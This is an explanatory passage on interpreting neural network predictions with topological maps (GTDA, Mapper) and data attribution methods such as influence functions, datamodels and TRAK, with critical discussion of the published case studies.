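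Smoothing can even reverse a prediction. Suppose there are only two classes, and the odd one out among the six photographs starts with a probability of 0.6 for "cat" instead of 0.9. Its smoothed value is about 0.37, so the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog". The pie chart still counts the photograph as a cat, but the photograph's place in the map depends on the smoothed value. A reader who sees one cat in a node full of dogs may conclude that the network treats this photograph much like the dogs, when part of the similarity comes from averaging it with them.

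A pie chart with two colours can have other causes. Splitting stops once a group has $K$ points or fewer, however much their predictions differ. Twenty connected points can therefore form one node even if the network classifies half of them as cats and half as dogs with high confidence. Merging can also combine groups with very different predictions, because it picks the smallest difference available, however large that difference is. Liu and colleagues treat mixed nodes as worth a closer look because they may lie on the border between two classes. That is reasonable, but a mixed node is not evidence that the network's predictions for the inputs in it were uncertain.

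The extra links need similar care. An ordinary link means that two groups share at least one input, whereas an added link joins groups that share none. The added link has some basis, since an edge in the data graph connects a point in one group to a point in the other. However, the rule again has no upper limit, so it links a small piece to its best available partner even if the predictions at the two ends are far apart.

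These links affect what an analyst calls a region. In the Mapper example, a path from the tabbies to the uncertain photographs meant that at least one photograph belonged to both groups. If an added link is the only connection between two groups, the network's predictions may jump there, and the groups might be better treated as separate regions. Liu and colleagues also draw their maps with an algorithm that positions nodes according to their links, so an added link can bring two pieces closer together on the page. GTDA saves the added links in a separate list, so an analyst can draw them in a different style.

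### Estimating errors from training labels

When Liu and colleagues enlarged one part of the Swiss roll's map, they saw that the network had assigned several points to the orange class, although no training or validation point from that class was nearby. They attributed these predictions to noisy links in the graph and used the observation to estimate automatically which predictions are wrong.

The estimate works on individual points, so GTDA first converts the Reeb network back into a graph of the data. This projected graph keeps the original edges within each group, leaves out the other edges, and then includes the added links. Let $A^{(R)}$ and $D^{(R)}$ be its adjacency and degree matrices. A table $\hat P^{(0)}$ holds the training labels, with a 1 in the column for each training point's class and a 0 everywhere else. GTDA spreads these labels with the same kind of formula that it used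 for smoothing:

$$\hat P^{(i)}=(1-\alpha)\hat P^{(0)}+\alpha\,(D^{(R)})^{-1}A^{(R)}\hat P^{(i-1)} .$$

After 10 or 20 steps, it rescales each row to add up to one. The result $\hat p_{ic}$ is the share of the support at point $i$ that comes from training labels of class $c$. If $\ell_i$ is the class that the network predicted, the estimated error is

$$e_i=1-\hat p_{i,\ell_i}.$$

For example, an unlabelled point with edges to two red training points and one blue one starts with zeros for both colours. After one step with $\alpha=0.5$, it has $0.5\times 2/3=1/3$ for red and $0.5\times 1/3=1/6$ for blue. Rescaling turns these into 2/3 and 1/3. The estimated error is therefore 2/3 if the network predicted "blue" and 1/3 if it predicted "red".

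Further steps add labels from more distant training points, halving the weight with each extra edge. The added links let labels reach small pieces of the map that contain no training points. If no label reaches a point, its row contains only zeros and the formula gives no estimate.

The formula does not include the network's confidence, so a "blue" prediction in the example gets an estimated error of 2/3 whether the network gave blue a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The probabilities affect the estimate only indirectly, through the groups that GTDA formed from them.

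To test the estimate, Liu and colleagues compared it with the network's real errors on the Swiss roll. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher estimated error than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two wrong predictions have estimates of 0.67 and 0.40, and three correct ones have 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. There are six pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction, and the wrong one has the higher estimate in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

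In pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction, GTDA's error estimate ranked the wrong one higher 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.95). The network's own uncertainty, one minus the probability of its predicted class, did so 87% of the time (an AUC of 0.87). AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so this result does not show that predictions with an estimated error of 2/3 are wrong two thirds of the time.

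The Swiss roll also suits the method because each class occupies one continuous stretch of the spiral, so a point's neighbours nearly always have the same label, except near the two boundaries between classes. The comparison with uncertainty doesn't show how much the Reeb network contributed, since spreading the same labels over the original data graph might have worked just as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can give similar estimates or even correct the wrong labels. They see GTDA's map as its advantage, because it lets a user without technical knowledge check why GTDA flagged a prediction.

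That check concerns the training labels around a point, not the network's reasons. The estimated error is high where nearby labels give little support to the network's output, so an AUC of 0.95 means that those labels tend to contradict the network's mistakes. This helps an analyst find the mistakes, but the map may not show what led to them. Liu and colleagues add that the network may have used other features of the data to reach the unsupported orange predictions.

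## What people have found by inspecting the maps

GTDA's error estimate picks out individual predictions, but Liu and colleagues meant the maps mainly for people to browse. Their 2022 preprint describes what they found on maps of photographs, gene variants, chest X-rays and shop products. They found some mistakes in the data, which anyone can confirm by looking. They also drew conclusions about what the networks rely on, which are much harder to confirm.

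### Seven cars among the gas pumps

Imagenette is a selection of ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, including churches, golf balls, gas pumps and cassette players. Liu and colleagues took a ResNet50 pretrained on the full ImageNet and retrained its last layer to choose among these ten classes. They then mapped all 13,394 photographs, 12,894 for training and 500 for testing.

To make the map easy to browse, they placed photographs along its links. For each pair of linked nodes, they chose the photographs in one group closest to the other group and cut away the backgrounds. In the part of the map where the network mostly predicted "gas pump", they found seven photographs of cars labeled "cassette player". They suspect the pictures came from advertisements for cars with a cassette player.

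Most of the seven mislabeled photographs would not have appeared in a list of the network's mistakes. Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer 100 times, and on average the network's output differed from the label for only 1.3 of the seven. For the rest, the output was "cassette player", even though the photographs showed cars. The class has 1,300 training photographs and only 50 test photographs, so most of the seven were probably training examples for which the last layer had learned to give that output.

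The cars were close to gas pumps in the graph, presumably because some gas pump photographs also contain cars, but the network's output for most of the cars was "cassette player". The region around the cars is useful for finding the wrong labels, but it would be a misleading explanation of the network's output because it suggests "gas pump" instead.

Liu and colleagues also ranked the cassette-player training photographs with influence functions and compared the 30 most confusing ones with GTDA's 30. Both lists contained photographs that looked ambiguous. GTDA took about a minute, and influence functions almost four hours. Nobody counted the wrong labels in each list, so speed is the only measured difference. The map also has the practical advantage of grouping similar problems, so an analyst who notices one car is likely to notice the rest.

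### How much the statistical checks add

The researchers wanted to know whether they had found the cars by luck. They decided that a map reveals the problem if it meets three criteria:

- All or most of the seven photographs are in the same connected piece of the map.
- Some of their neighbours belong to another class.
- The paths between them are short.

All 100 maps passed. All seven photographs met the criteria in 74 maps, six did in 22, five in two, and only four in the remaining two. The longest path between any two of the photographs was four steps, and in most maps it was two.

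The 100 runs all used the same embeddings, which came from the last convolutional layer and were unaffected by retraining the final layer. The graph of nearest neighbours should therefore have been identical every time, and only the class probabilities that GTDA used as lenses could vary. The result shows that the finding holds under small changes in the final layer, but it does not amount to 100 independent confirmations. Networks trained from scratch would each have had their own embeddings, and might not have placed the seven cars together so reliably.

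The embeddings used to build the graph also differ slightly from what the final layer receives. ResNet50 normally averages each channel over the whole photograph before that layer, but Liu and colleagues took each channel's maximum, a technique from image search. Two photographs that share one small, striking detail can be close by this measure even if their averages are quite different.

In a further check, they drew seven photographs at random from each connected piece of one map. They repeated this 10,000 times, and no group met all the criteria. But the result would have been the same if the cars had been of no interest at all, because seven random photographs are rarely close together. Suppose that a piece of the map has 52 nodes in a chain, each with 25 photographs. The chance that six further photographs all fall in the same node as the first, or in one of the two next to it, is about

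$$\left(\frac{3}{52}\right)^6\approx 4\times10^{-8},$$

or one in 27 million. Ten thousand draws would almost certainly produce no such group.

The criteria also describe a group the researchers had already found. Seven correctly labelled photographs of gas pumps next to some garbage trucks on the map could meet all of them. A more demanding test would be to take many tight groups of photographs near a change of class and count how many have wrong labels. An analyst would then know how often a suspicious spot on the map is a real problem.

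### From groups of photographs to what the network uses

The other Imagenette classes also split into recognisable groups. Church interiors were in one piece of the map and exteriors in others. Golf ball photographs formed groups showing a single large ball, many small balls, a ball on grass, and people playing golf. Some photographs labelled "parachute" showed little but sky. Liu and colleagues call the result a visual taxonomy that suggests what ResNet50 uses to categorise the images.

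Dong, Boström and colleagues took the same step when they concluded from the triangular ears of a cat's neighbours that ears were important. The groups show that the embedding separates church interiors from exteriors, but the last layer may ignore that difference, since the network labels both "church". Cutting the backgrounds out of the displayed photographs adds another risk. In some groups of English springer spaniels, the background took up most of the picture, and a viewer who saw only the dogs could easily assume that the network was recognising them.

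Liu and colleagues used the same approach to study differences between networks on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They compared AlexNet, which classifies about 60% of test photographs correctly, with ResNet-50 (about 75%), and then ResNet-50 with the newer VOLO (about 87%). For each map, they used both networks' class probabilities as lenses but built the graph from the more accurate network's embeddings. The first map therefore shows AlexNet's errors on photographs grouped by their similarity in ResNet-50's embeddings.

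For screwdrivers, both networks did well when the handle and tip were clearly visible. When the photograph showed only the tip or part of the handle, or a person using the tool, AlexNet usually failed, while ResNet-50 stayed accurate. In the "hook" class, ResNet-50 often answered "chain" for photographs that contained both a hook and a chain. Average accuracy would not have revealed these patterns. One way to test the screwdriver pattern would be to crop the handles out of clear photographs and check whether AlexNet's accuracy falls. The preprint does not report such a test, so poor lighting or a cluttered background could still account for some of the difference.

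The conclusion about desktop computers is weaker. VOLO tended to predict "desktop computer" for photographs that showed a desk, a monitor and a computer together, including some with labels such as "screen" or "mouse". Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that VOLO is less affected by other objects, but a network that predicted "desktop computer" too often would look the same on the map. The two networks were about equally accurate on this class, so their accuracy doesn't favour either explanation.

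The ImageNet maps are also too large to inspect in full. The one for AlexNet and ResNet-50 has 63,239 nodes in 3,395 separate pieces. The preprint discusses a handful of classes, and readers can't judge how typical those are.

### Looking inside the network for the cause of a failure

An earlier Mapper study, *Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018), went further in connecting groups of errors to the network's internal workings. It trained a small network on clean MNIST digits. The network was 99% accurate on clean digits but about 40% accurate on 10,000 test images with a quarter of their pixels flipped at random.

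They built their maps from 9,472 numbers that the network computed for each image in its later layers. The lenses were the direction in which these numbers varied most, the probability of the predicted digit, the probability of the true digit, and the true digit itself. A community detection algorithm, which looks for densely linked parts of a graph, then divided each map into groups with similar levels of error. Groups with at least 15 images and below-normal accuracy counted as failure modes. The researchers repeated the procedure on five overlapping portions of the data and found 37 to 41 failure modes in each. Together, these failure modes covered about 62% of the corrupted images and almost none of the clean ones.

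With the true digit as a lens, the groups depend on the digit as well as on how the network arranges its inputs. Two noisy images that the network represents in nearly the same way go into different groups if one is a 5 and the other is an 8. Carlsson and colleagues chose this lens so that every group would have a single correct answer, which they could later use to fix the errors.

They examined three groups of noisy 5s that the network tended to classify as 8s. For each group, they searched the second-to-last inner layer for the units whose activity differed most from their activity on a group of correctly classified 5s. They then made heatmaps to see which pixels affected those units. Two of the units seemed to respond to the shape of a 5. In one failure group, the heatmaps for these two units were blank for 82% and 92% of the images, meaning the units did not respond. In another group,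 where the network still gave "5" a substantial probability, the figures were 36% and 61%. Other units seemed to respond to closed loops, and stray pixels that closed a loop in a 5 often affected them strongly.

This is better evidence about the network than shared features in a set of photographs, because it concerns units that take part in the computation. The explanation that noise hides the 5 and completes the loops of an 8 is also specific enough to test. However, Carlsson and colleagues decided what each unit detects by looking at the heatmaps, and displayed some of the clearest ones. They did not switch off the loop units or remove the stray pixels to see whether the network's answer returned to 5.

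They also used the failure modes to correct the network. For each group, they trained a simple classifier to recognise similar images. When a new image matched a group, they replaced the network's answer with the group's true digit. On 10,000 newly corrupted images, this raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.5%.

Those images had new noise but showed the same test digits as the images used to build the maps. On images held out from the maps, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 75.8%. About half of these images were clean and the correction hardly affected them, so the gain on the corrupted half was about 13 points, compared with 19 in the other test. Some of the larger gain may come from reusing the same handwritten digits. Carlsson and colleagues compared the result only with the uncorrected network, so we don't know whether adding noisy digits to the training set would have worked better.

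Either way, the corrected answers are no longer the network's own. The inner layers evidently held information that the last layer did not use, as was the case when NNK outperformed the layer it replaced.

### Correcting predictions about gene variants

The largest correction in the GTDA preprint concerns BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. ClinVar, a public database, lists variants of the gene and whether anyone has classified them as harmful. Liu and colleagues used 23,376 of its records. A record counted as harmful if at least one submission listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. All other records counted as non-harmful, including those with no established significance, so the non-harmful label often means only that nobody has reported harm.

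The embeddings came from Enformer, a network that predicts gene activity from a stretch of DNA 196,608 letters long. Liu and colleagues ran it on the normal sequence and on the sequence with the variant, and the difference between the two outputs gave 5,313 numbers for each record. They then trained a logistic regression, which classifies each record using a weighted sum of these numbers, on half of the records and tested it on the other half. Enformer does not predict harm, so all the decisions on the map come from the logistic regression.

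GTDA's error estimate predicted the classifier's mistakes with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for the classifier's own uncertainty. Liu and colleagues then flipped each prediction whose estimated error was larger than the probability of the predicted class. This raised accuracy from 0.87 to 0.98 on the training records and from 0.78 to 0.86 on the test records.

We can learn very little from the training figure, because GTDA used the training labels to make the estimates. As GTDA spreads the labels over the map, each training record keeps half of its own label at every step and its neighbours add at most half, so its own label always has at least half of the support. If the classifier was right about a training record, the estimated error is therefore at most 0.5. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is at least 0.5, so the rule does not flip the prediction. Unless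 the final rescaling of the estimates changes this, flipping predictions can raise training accuracy but not lower it, however bad the map is.

The test figure looks much more reliable. An improvement of eight points on 11,688 records means about 935 more correct answers, which removes more than a third of the mistakes. The extra information probably comes from the labels of nearby training records. Logistic regression has only one weight for each of its 5,313 inputs, so it cannot follow every local pattern. GTDA can follow these patterns, so it uses information about the variants that the classifier did not.

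A more troubling possible source is duplicated data. Each ClinVar record gives a variant's position in one of two versions of the human reference genome, hg19 or hg38, and Liu and colleagues used whichever version the record specified. They counted the single-letter changes and other variants in each connected piece of the map, and the counts are even numbers in one piece after another: 180 and 14 in the first, 66 and 280 in the next. The most likely reason is that the variants appear twice, once for each version of the genome.

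If so, and if the division into halves was random, about half of the test records had a near-identical copy in the training set, with the same label. The copy would usually be the nearest neighbour, and GTDA would take its label. Before flipping, 22% of the test predictions were wrong. About half of those, or 11% of all test records, would have had a labelled copy, more than enough to explain a gain of eight points. The logistic regression would have benefited much less from the copies, because it can't look up individual records. Repeating the experiment with both copies of each variant on the same side of the split would show how much of the improvement is real.

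### Position and type of mutation

The BRCA1 map also showed that variants from the same part of the gene tend to be in the same piece. This is unsurprising, as Liu and colleagues say, because most variants change only one or two letters, so Enformer receives almost the same long sequence for two variants at nearby positions.

They also suggest that the map reflects the three-dimensional structure of part of the protein. The map's colours show exons, the stretches of the gene that carry the instructions for the protein. Each exon is continuous, so position along the gene could produce the pattern without any information about three-dimensional shape. The researchers shuffled the embeddings 10,000 times, rebuilt the graph each time, and never found a comparable concentration of one exon. But shuffling removes every connection between a variant and its embedding, including position, so this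 test can't distinguish position from structure.

Within one small region, covering about 17 amino acids of the protein, the map still had both harmful and non-harmful predictions. The variants predicted to be harmful were insertions, deletions and duplications, while the others changed a single DNA letter. This makes biological sense, because adding or removing letters can alter everything that follows. The pattern held across the protein-coding regions examined, where insertions, deletions and duplications made up 70% of the variants predicted to be harmful and 6% of the others.

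But these figures describe the predictions after GTDA had flipped the suspect ones. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the ClinVar labels that GTDA spread over the map, and the preprint does not give the percentages for the classifier's original output. The very small p-values for the individual pieces of the map are also too low if each variant is counted twice. The exceptions may be more useful to an analyst. In one piece, 34 of the 40 variants that were not single-letter changes were predicted to be non-harmful, which differs markedly from the rest of the map.

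### Using failed estimates to find bad labels

GTDA's error estimate was badly wrong for some of the BRCA1 records. When Liu and colleagues examined a few of these, they found unreliable labels on those records or nearby ones. They turned this into a general method that treats a label as suspect if the estimated and actual errors differ by more than 0.5.

With two classes, the classifier's prediction turns out to have no direct part in this test. Let $y_i$ be the recorded label, $\hat p_{i,y_i}$ the share of nearby support for it, and $t_i$ the actual error, which is 1 if the prediction conflicts with the label and 0 if it doesn't. If the prediction matches the label, $t_i$ is 0 and the estimated error $e_i$ is $1-\hat p_{i,y_i}$. If it conflicts, $t_i$ is 1 and $e_i$ is $\hat p_{i,y_i}$. The difference is the same in both cases:

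$$|e_i-t_i|=1-\hat p_{i,y_i}.$$

For example, if 30% of the support around an X-ray is for its label "normal", the difference is 0.7 whatever the network predicted. Apart from rescaling the estimates, the method flags a record whenever the other class has more support among the labels around it. The predictions matter only because GTDA used them to form the groups. The method is therefore similar to MARGIN and the other graph methods for finding label errors, and its results are best read as evidence about the data.

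The method passed a good test on chest X-rays as a way to check data. The dataset has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and software had extracted the labels from written reports, which is an error-prone process. Liu and colleagues used CheXNet, a network that scores each image for 14 diseases, and reduced its output to normal or abnormal. Experienced radiologists had separately labelled 810 of the test images, and they disagreed with the original normal-or-abnormal label on 222 of them.

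GTDA flagged 265 of the 810 images, and the radiologists' labels confirmed errors in 138 of them. Picking 265 images at random would have found about 73 errors. GTDA's AUC was 0.75, against 0.60 for a method that relies on the network's confidence in the recorded label. This is the most convincing of the GTDA case studies because the wrong labels are real and the experts who identified them had no connection with the map. The result is still modest in practice, since nearly half of the flags were false and GTDA missed 84 errors.

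The accuracy of the flags also varied a great deal across the map. The preprint's illustration shows a piece where 14 of the 17 flags were correct (82%), which makes GTDA look much more accurate than it was overall (52%). In the pieces where the radiologists found no errors, GTDA flagged 33 of 208 images.

For BRCA1 there was no expert panel, so Liu and colleagues looked for signs of doubt in ClinVar itself. They found 2,031 badly wrong estimates across 771 nodes of the map, and 662 of those nodes contained at least one record with an insignificant or conflicting result. The preprint gives this as 81%, although 662 out of 771 is 86%.

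Neither percentage means much without the rate for the remaining nodes, which the preprint leaves out. GTDA stopped splitting when a group had at most 30 records, and a group of that size can easily contain one doubtful record by chance. If 10% of all records were doubtful and they were scattered at random, the share of 20-record nodes with at least one would be

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88.$$

The observed 86% would then be slightly below what chance alone would produce. If only 2% of the records were doubtful, chance would produce 33%, and 86% would be striking. The claim that bad labels explain the failed estimates depends entirely on the share of doubtful records, which is missing.

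### Product categories that overlap

Label problems can also come from the list of classes itself. Liu and colleagues mapped 39,747 computer products from Amazon, linked when customers bought or viewed them together. They trained a graph neural network on 10% of the labels to sort the products into ten categories. The map showed that the network often confused "Routers" and "Networking Products", as well as "Data Storage" and "Computer Components".

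Inspecting the products showed that the categories overlap. A router is a networking product, and the mixed pieces of the map held many modems and wireless access points. Similarly, the confused part of "Data Storage" consisted largely of internal drives, which are also computer components. External drives, such as USB sticks, caused much less confusion. The labeling method may also have contributed. The researchers read each product's list of categories from the most general to the most specific and stopped at the first match, so a router also listed under "Networking Products" would get that broader label.

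They conclude that a better algorithm is unlikely to help much unless the labels improve. They repeated the analysis with a newer graph neural network, and then on the original version of the dataset, and found the same confusions. This is reasonable evidence that the problem is not peculiar to one network, but the results are less independent than they seem, because both networks received the co-purchase links as input and GTDA used the same links to draw the map. If people tend to buy routers and modems together, that association affects both networks and the map.

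Anyone can see that the categories overlap without using statistics, since a router belongs in both. Like the mislabelled cars, the overlap is easy to confirm once the map has shown someone where to look. The map's benefit is then the time it saves, so it should be compared with other ways of finding the same problem. For the product categories, counting which classes the network confuses with each other would probably have pointed to the same pairs, though not to the internal drives within one of them.

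### Whether a map helps its users

In the GTDA preprint, the researchers who browsed the maps had also built them, so they knew how the method worked and could try different settings until a picture made sense. Their claim that the maps also help people without technical knowledge needs evidence from such people.

Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues (2024) did consult outside users about their related tool, *MOUNTAINEER*. It applies Mapper to feature attributions, which score how much each feature of an input, such as a loan applicant's income, contributed to a prediction. Each node on its maps groups inputs with similar predicted probabilities and attributions. A user can select a node on the map for one attribution method and see where the same inputs fall on the map for another. If the inputs scatter on the second map, the two methods disagree about them.

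The practitioners who advised on the design saw promise in the maps, but objected that they could learn nothing about the underlying model, data or explanations from a Mapper graph alone. They also worried that a difference between two graphs might come from a poor choice of parameters. Solunke and colleagues responded by linking each node to the original data and attributions, and by choosing parameters automatically according to how stable the resulting graph is.

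They evaluated the finished tool through two case studies and interviews with three industry experts. Interviews are good for finding confusing displays and missing features, but they can't establish that users make better judgements with the tool. An expert may well find a map persuasive when it is wrong, the danger Jacovi and Goldberg described in their example of the judge.

A controlled experiment could measure this. Participants would see an input and the network's output, then judge whether the output is correct. One group would also see the nearest training examples, another would see a region map, and a third would see neither. The test set would need to include enough of the network's mistakes to show whether explanations help people catch errors or only make people more willing to agree with the network. Finding that the nearest examples help would not show that maps do too. Someone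 who sees five photographs only has to compare them with the input, whereas a map's user must also decide where to look and understand what a mixed node or an added link means.

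## Whether the named examples caused the decision

Deleting training photographs can correct an output only if training on them influenced that output. The direct way to check is to remove them, retrain the network and see whether the prediction changes. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) describes this as the "gold-standard" test of an attribution method, though it is computationally intensive.

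### Removing examples and training again

Leave-one-out retraining removes one example at a time, retrains the network, and takes the change in the output as that example's influence. For CIFAR-10 this requires 50,000 training runs, and even those would not be enough. Each run starts from random parameters and goes through the images in random order, so two networks trained on the same data can give different answers.

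Suppose 20% of the networks trained on the full dataset output "dog" for the test photograph. If an analyst removes one cat, retrains once and gets "dog", the removal may have had nothing to do with it. If eight of ten retrained networks output "dog", chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce such a result less than once in 10,000 sets of ten.

Averaging over several networks reduces the noise, but it changes what is being explained. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *Datamodels* that their method describes the whole class of models that a training procedure can produce, not one specific model. An auditor may care more about the one network that a company uses.

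### Five near-identical photographs

Suppose the test photograph shows a cat in a cardboard box, and its five nearest neighbours are near-identical training photographs of another cat in a box, each with a neighbour weight of 0.2. No other training photograph looks like them, and the network learns to recognise cats in boxes as long as the training set includes at least one of the five.

| Photographs removed | Neighbour weight removed | Output after retraining |
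|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | cat |
| Four | 0.8 | cat |
| All five | 1.0 | dog |

A weight of 0.2 is a photograph's share of the vote and doesn't measure how much the photograph contributed to causing the decision. Deleting the photographs one after another doesn't weaken the prediction by a fifth each time. The first four deletions have no effect, and the last one flips the label. Leave-one-out retraining is also misleading here, because it gives each photograph an influence of zero, although the five together decide the output.

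NNK might put nearly all the weight on one of the five photographs. That photograph would look like the sole cause, but deleting it wouldn't change the decision either.

If the training set also contained hundreds of other cats in boxes, the weights could be the same, and removing all five photographs would probably leave the output at "cat", much as with Yadav and Chaudhuri's MNIST digits. An analyst therefore can't tell whether the neighbours are necessary, either from the weights alone or by repeating the vote without those neighbours in the same embedding.

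### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from the network that already exists. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters, $L(z_i;\theta)$ the loss on training example $z_i$, and $f(x;\theta)$ the output of interest, such as the score for "cat". The Hessian $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around $\theta^*$. With $n$ training examples, the estimate is

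$$f(x;\theta^*)-f(x;\theta^*_{-i})\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x;\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*_{-i}$ stands for the parameters after training without example $i$. The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the example pushed the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns this push into a distance, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it is steep. The first gradient then converts the movement into a change in the output. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, write the same product without the factor $-1/n$.

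To see how the formula works, suppose a one-parameter model learns the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising $\tfrac12(\theta-y_i)^2$, so $\theta^*=4$. For the number 10, the gradient of the loss is $4-10=-6$, and $H$ is 1, so the formula estimates that removing the 10 would lower the average by $6/5$, or 1.2. Removing it lowers the average from 4 to 2.5, a change of 1.5. The estimate is too small because it leaves out the change in curvature from having one fewer example. With thousands of examples, this error almost disappears.

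The other assumptions are harder to meet in a deep network. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, since otherwise $H$ has no inverse. The removal must also be small enough for this curvature to predict where retraining would end up. Training usually stops before an exact minimum, and networks with millions of parameters have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Park and colleagues had to apply influence functions to only the last layer of their networks, because including more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory.

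Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) call influence functions in deep learning "fragile" in their paper's title. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023) cites that paper for finding that the estimates can vary wildly with architecture and regularisation. Park and colleagues cite Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) among the papers showing that the estimates can be poor for deep networks.

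Influence functions also estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' effects. If the five cats in boxes were each correctly given a leave-one-out score of zero, the estimated effect of the group would also be zero.

### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

Ilyas and colleagues replaced the local formula with a very large number of real training runs. They trained networks on random subsets of the data, then fitted a linear function that predicts the output for one test image from a list of which training images were present:

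$$g(S')=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i .$$

They called this function a datamodel. Each $\theta_i$ is the score of one training image, not a network parameter as in the influence formula. The function predicts the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They fitted it by minimising the squared error plus a penalty that sets many of the image scores to zero.

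For CIFAR-10 they trained 300,000 small networks, each on half of the training set. For networks trained on new random subsets, the predicted and actual average margins had a correlation above 0.99. They also used the scores to choose which training images to remove for each test image. They estimated that for half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images, 0.4% of the training set, was enough to cause misclassification. Changing labels instead took only 35 images. An explanation that lists five or ten neighbours may therefore show only a small fraction of the training images that affect the decision.

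Datamodels do not remove the problem of redundancy. Let the output for the cat in the box be 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". If each training image is present with probability $\alpha$, a photograph makes a difference only when the other four are absent, so its average effect is

$$(1-\alpha)^4 .$$

With half of the data, each score is 0.0625, so the five scores add up to about 0.31, although removing all five examples changes the output by 1. With a tenth of the data, each score is 0.66, and they add up to 3.3. In leave-one-out retraining, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the effect is close to zero. All these numbers are correct averages, but each measures an example's effect when training on a different fraction of the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of the data and found that the most useful fraction varied with the setting.

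Park and colleagues turned the prediction of retrained outputs into a standard test, the linear datamodeling score. Given any method's scores $\tau_i$ for a test image $x$, the test has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set and train networks on each.
2. Record the average output for $x$ of the networks trained on each subset.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
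4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the real outputs.

In symbols, with $\rho$ for Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(x;\theta^*(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half of the data, and trained five networks per subset. They averaged the score over 2,000 test examples. A score of 1 means the method puts all the subsets in the right order, and a method that orders them at random scores about 0.

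Neighbour weights can do badly on this test even when they identify the decisive group. Suppose four subsets contain five, three, one and none of the cats in boxes, so the weights predict 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If the real margins are 2.0, 2.2, 2.1 and −0.5, the correlation is 0.4. If the last subset instead contained two of the photographs and had a margin of 2.3, the correlation would drop to −0.4, because the remaining differences between the margins are just noise. A random half of the data leaves out all five photographs only about once in 32 draws, so the test rarely includes a subset that would reveal the group's effect.

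### TRAK

TRAK aims for the accuracy of datamodels with far fewer training runs. It treats the trained network as if its output were linear in the parameters, with the gradient of the output as the list of features for each example. It then compresses each gradient with a random projection to a shorter list, $\phi$, of 20,000 numbers for CIFAR-10. In this simplified model, an estimate of leave-one-out influence needs only one matrix inversion:

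$$\tau_i(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the network's probability for the correct label of example $i$. The inverse discounts features that many examples share, somewhat as NNK discounts neighbours that resemble one another. The factor $1-p_i$ gives little weight to examples that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. TRAK averages these quantities over several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the training examples.

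With 20 networks on CIFAR-10, TRAK reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.27 in 20 minutes of computation. Influence functions scored 0.04 and took about 20,000 minutes. TRAK also scored higher on ImageNet (0.19 against 0.04) and on a language task of matching questions with sentences that answer them (0.42 against 0.11). Datamodels could still score higher than TRAK with enough training runs.

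Park and colleagues also tested embedding similarity, the dot product of the last embeddings, negated if the labels differed. They concluded that it, like influence functions, could not be used to make meaningful predictions about retrained networks.

They then tested CLIP, a system that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained ten times. Removing the examples TRAK scored highest reduced the similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all pairs. Removing the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own embedding reduced it by 0.11, so the neighbours had some effect but were clearly not the examples that mattered most. In one case, the nearest neighbour had a negative TRAK score, meaning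 it was predicted to make the match worse.

### Neighbours that pass the retraining test

Singla and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about similarity. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs without labels, using a method called MoCo, and used its embedding rather than the classifier's own to rank the training photographs of the test image's class by similarity to the test image. To measure similarity, they fitted a linear boundary between the test image and all the training images of its class, which emphasises whatever is unusual about the test image.

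For each of 100 test images, the researchers searched for the smallest number of top-ranked training photographs whose removal made retrained networks misclassify the image on average. They trained five networks at each step and removed at most 1,280 photographs. The table compares three methods by the share of test images whose classification each method flipped and by linear datamodeling score.

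| Method | Networks trained to compute scores | Test images flipped | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo neighbours | 1 | 55% | 0.08 |
| TRAK | 20 | 28% | 0.15 |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 31% | 0.24 |

The neighbours do best on the removal test and worst on the datamodeling test. Removal depends mainly on the top of the ranking, where similarity works well, while the datamodeling test depends on scores across the whole training set. For the datamodeling test, Singla and colleagues had to include images from other classes and set all but the top 5% of scores to zero. They consider removal the better guide to whether a method is useful for debugging, which is reasonable if the aim is to find a group of images to inspect or delete.

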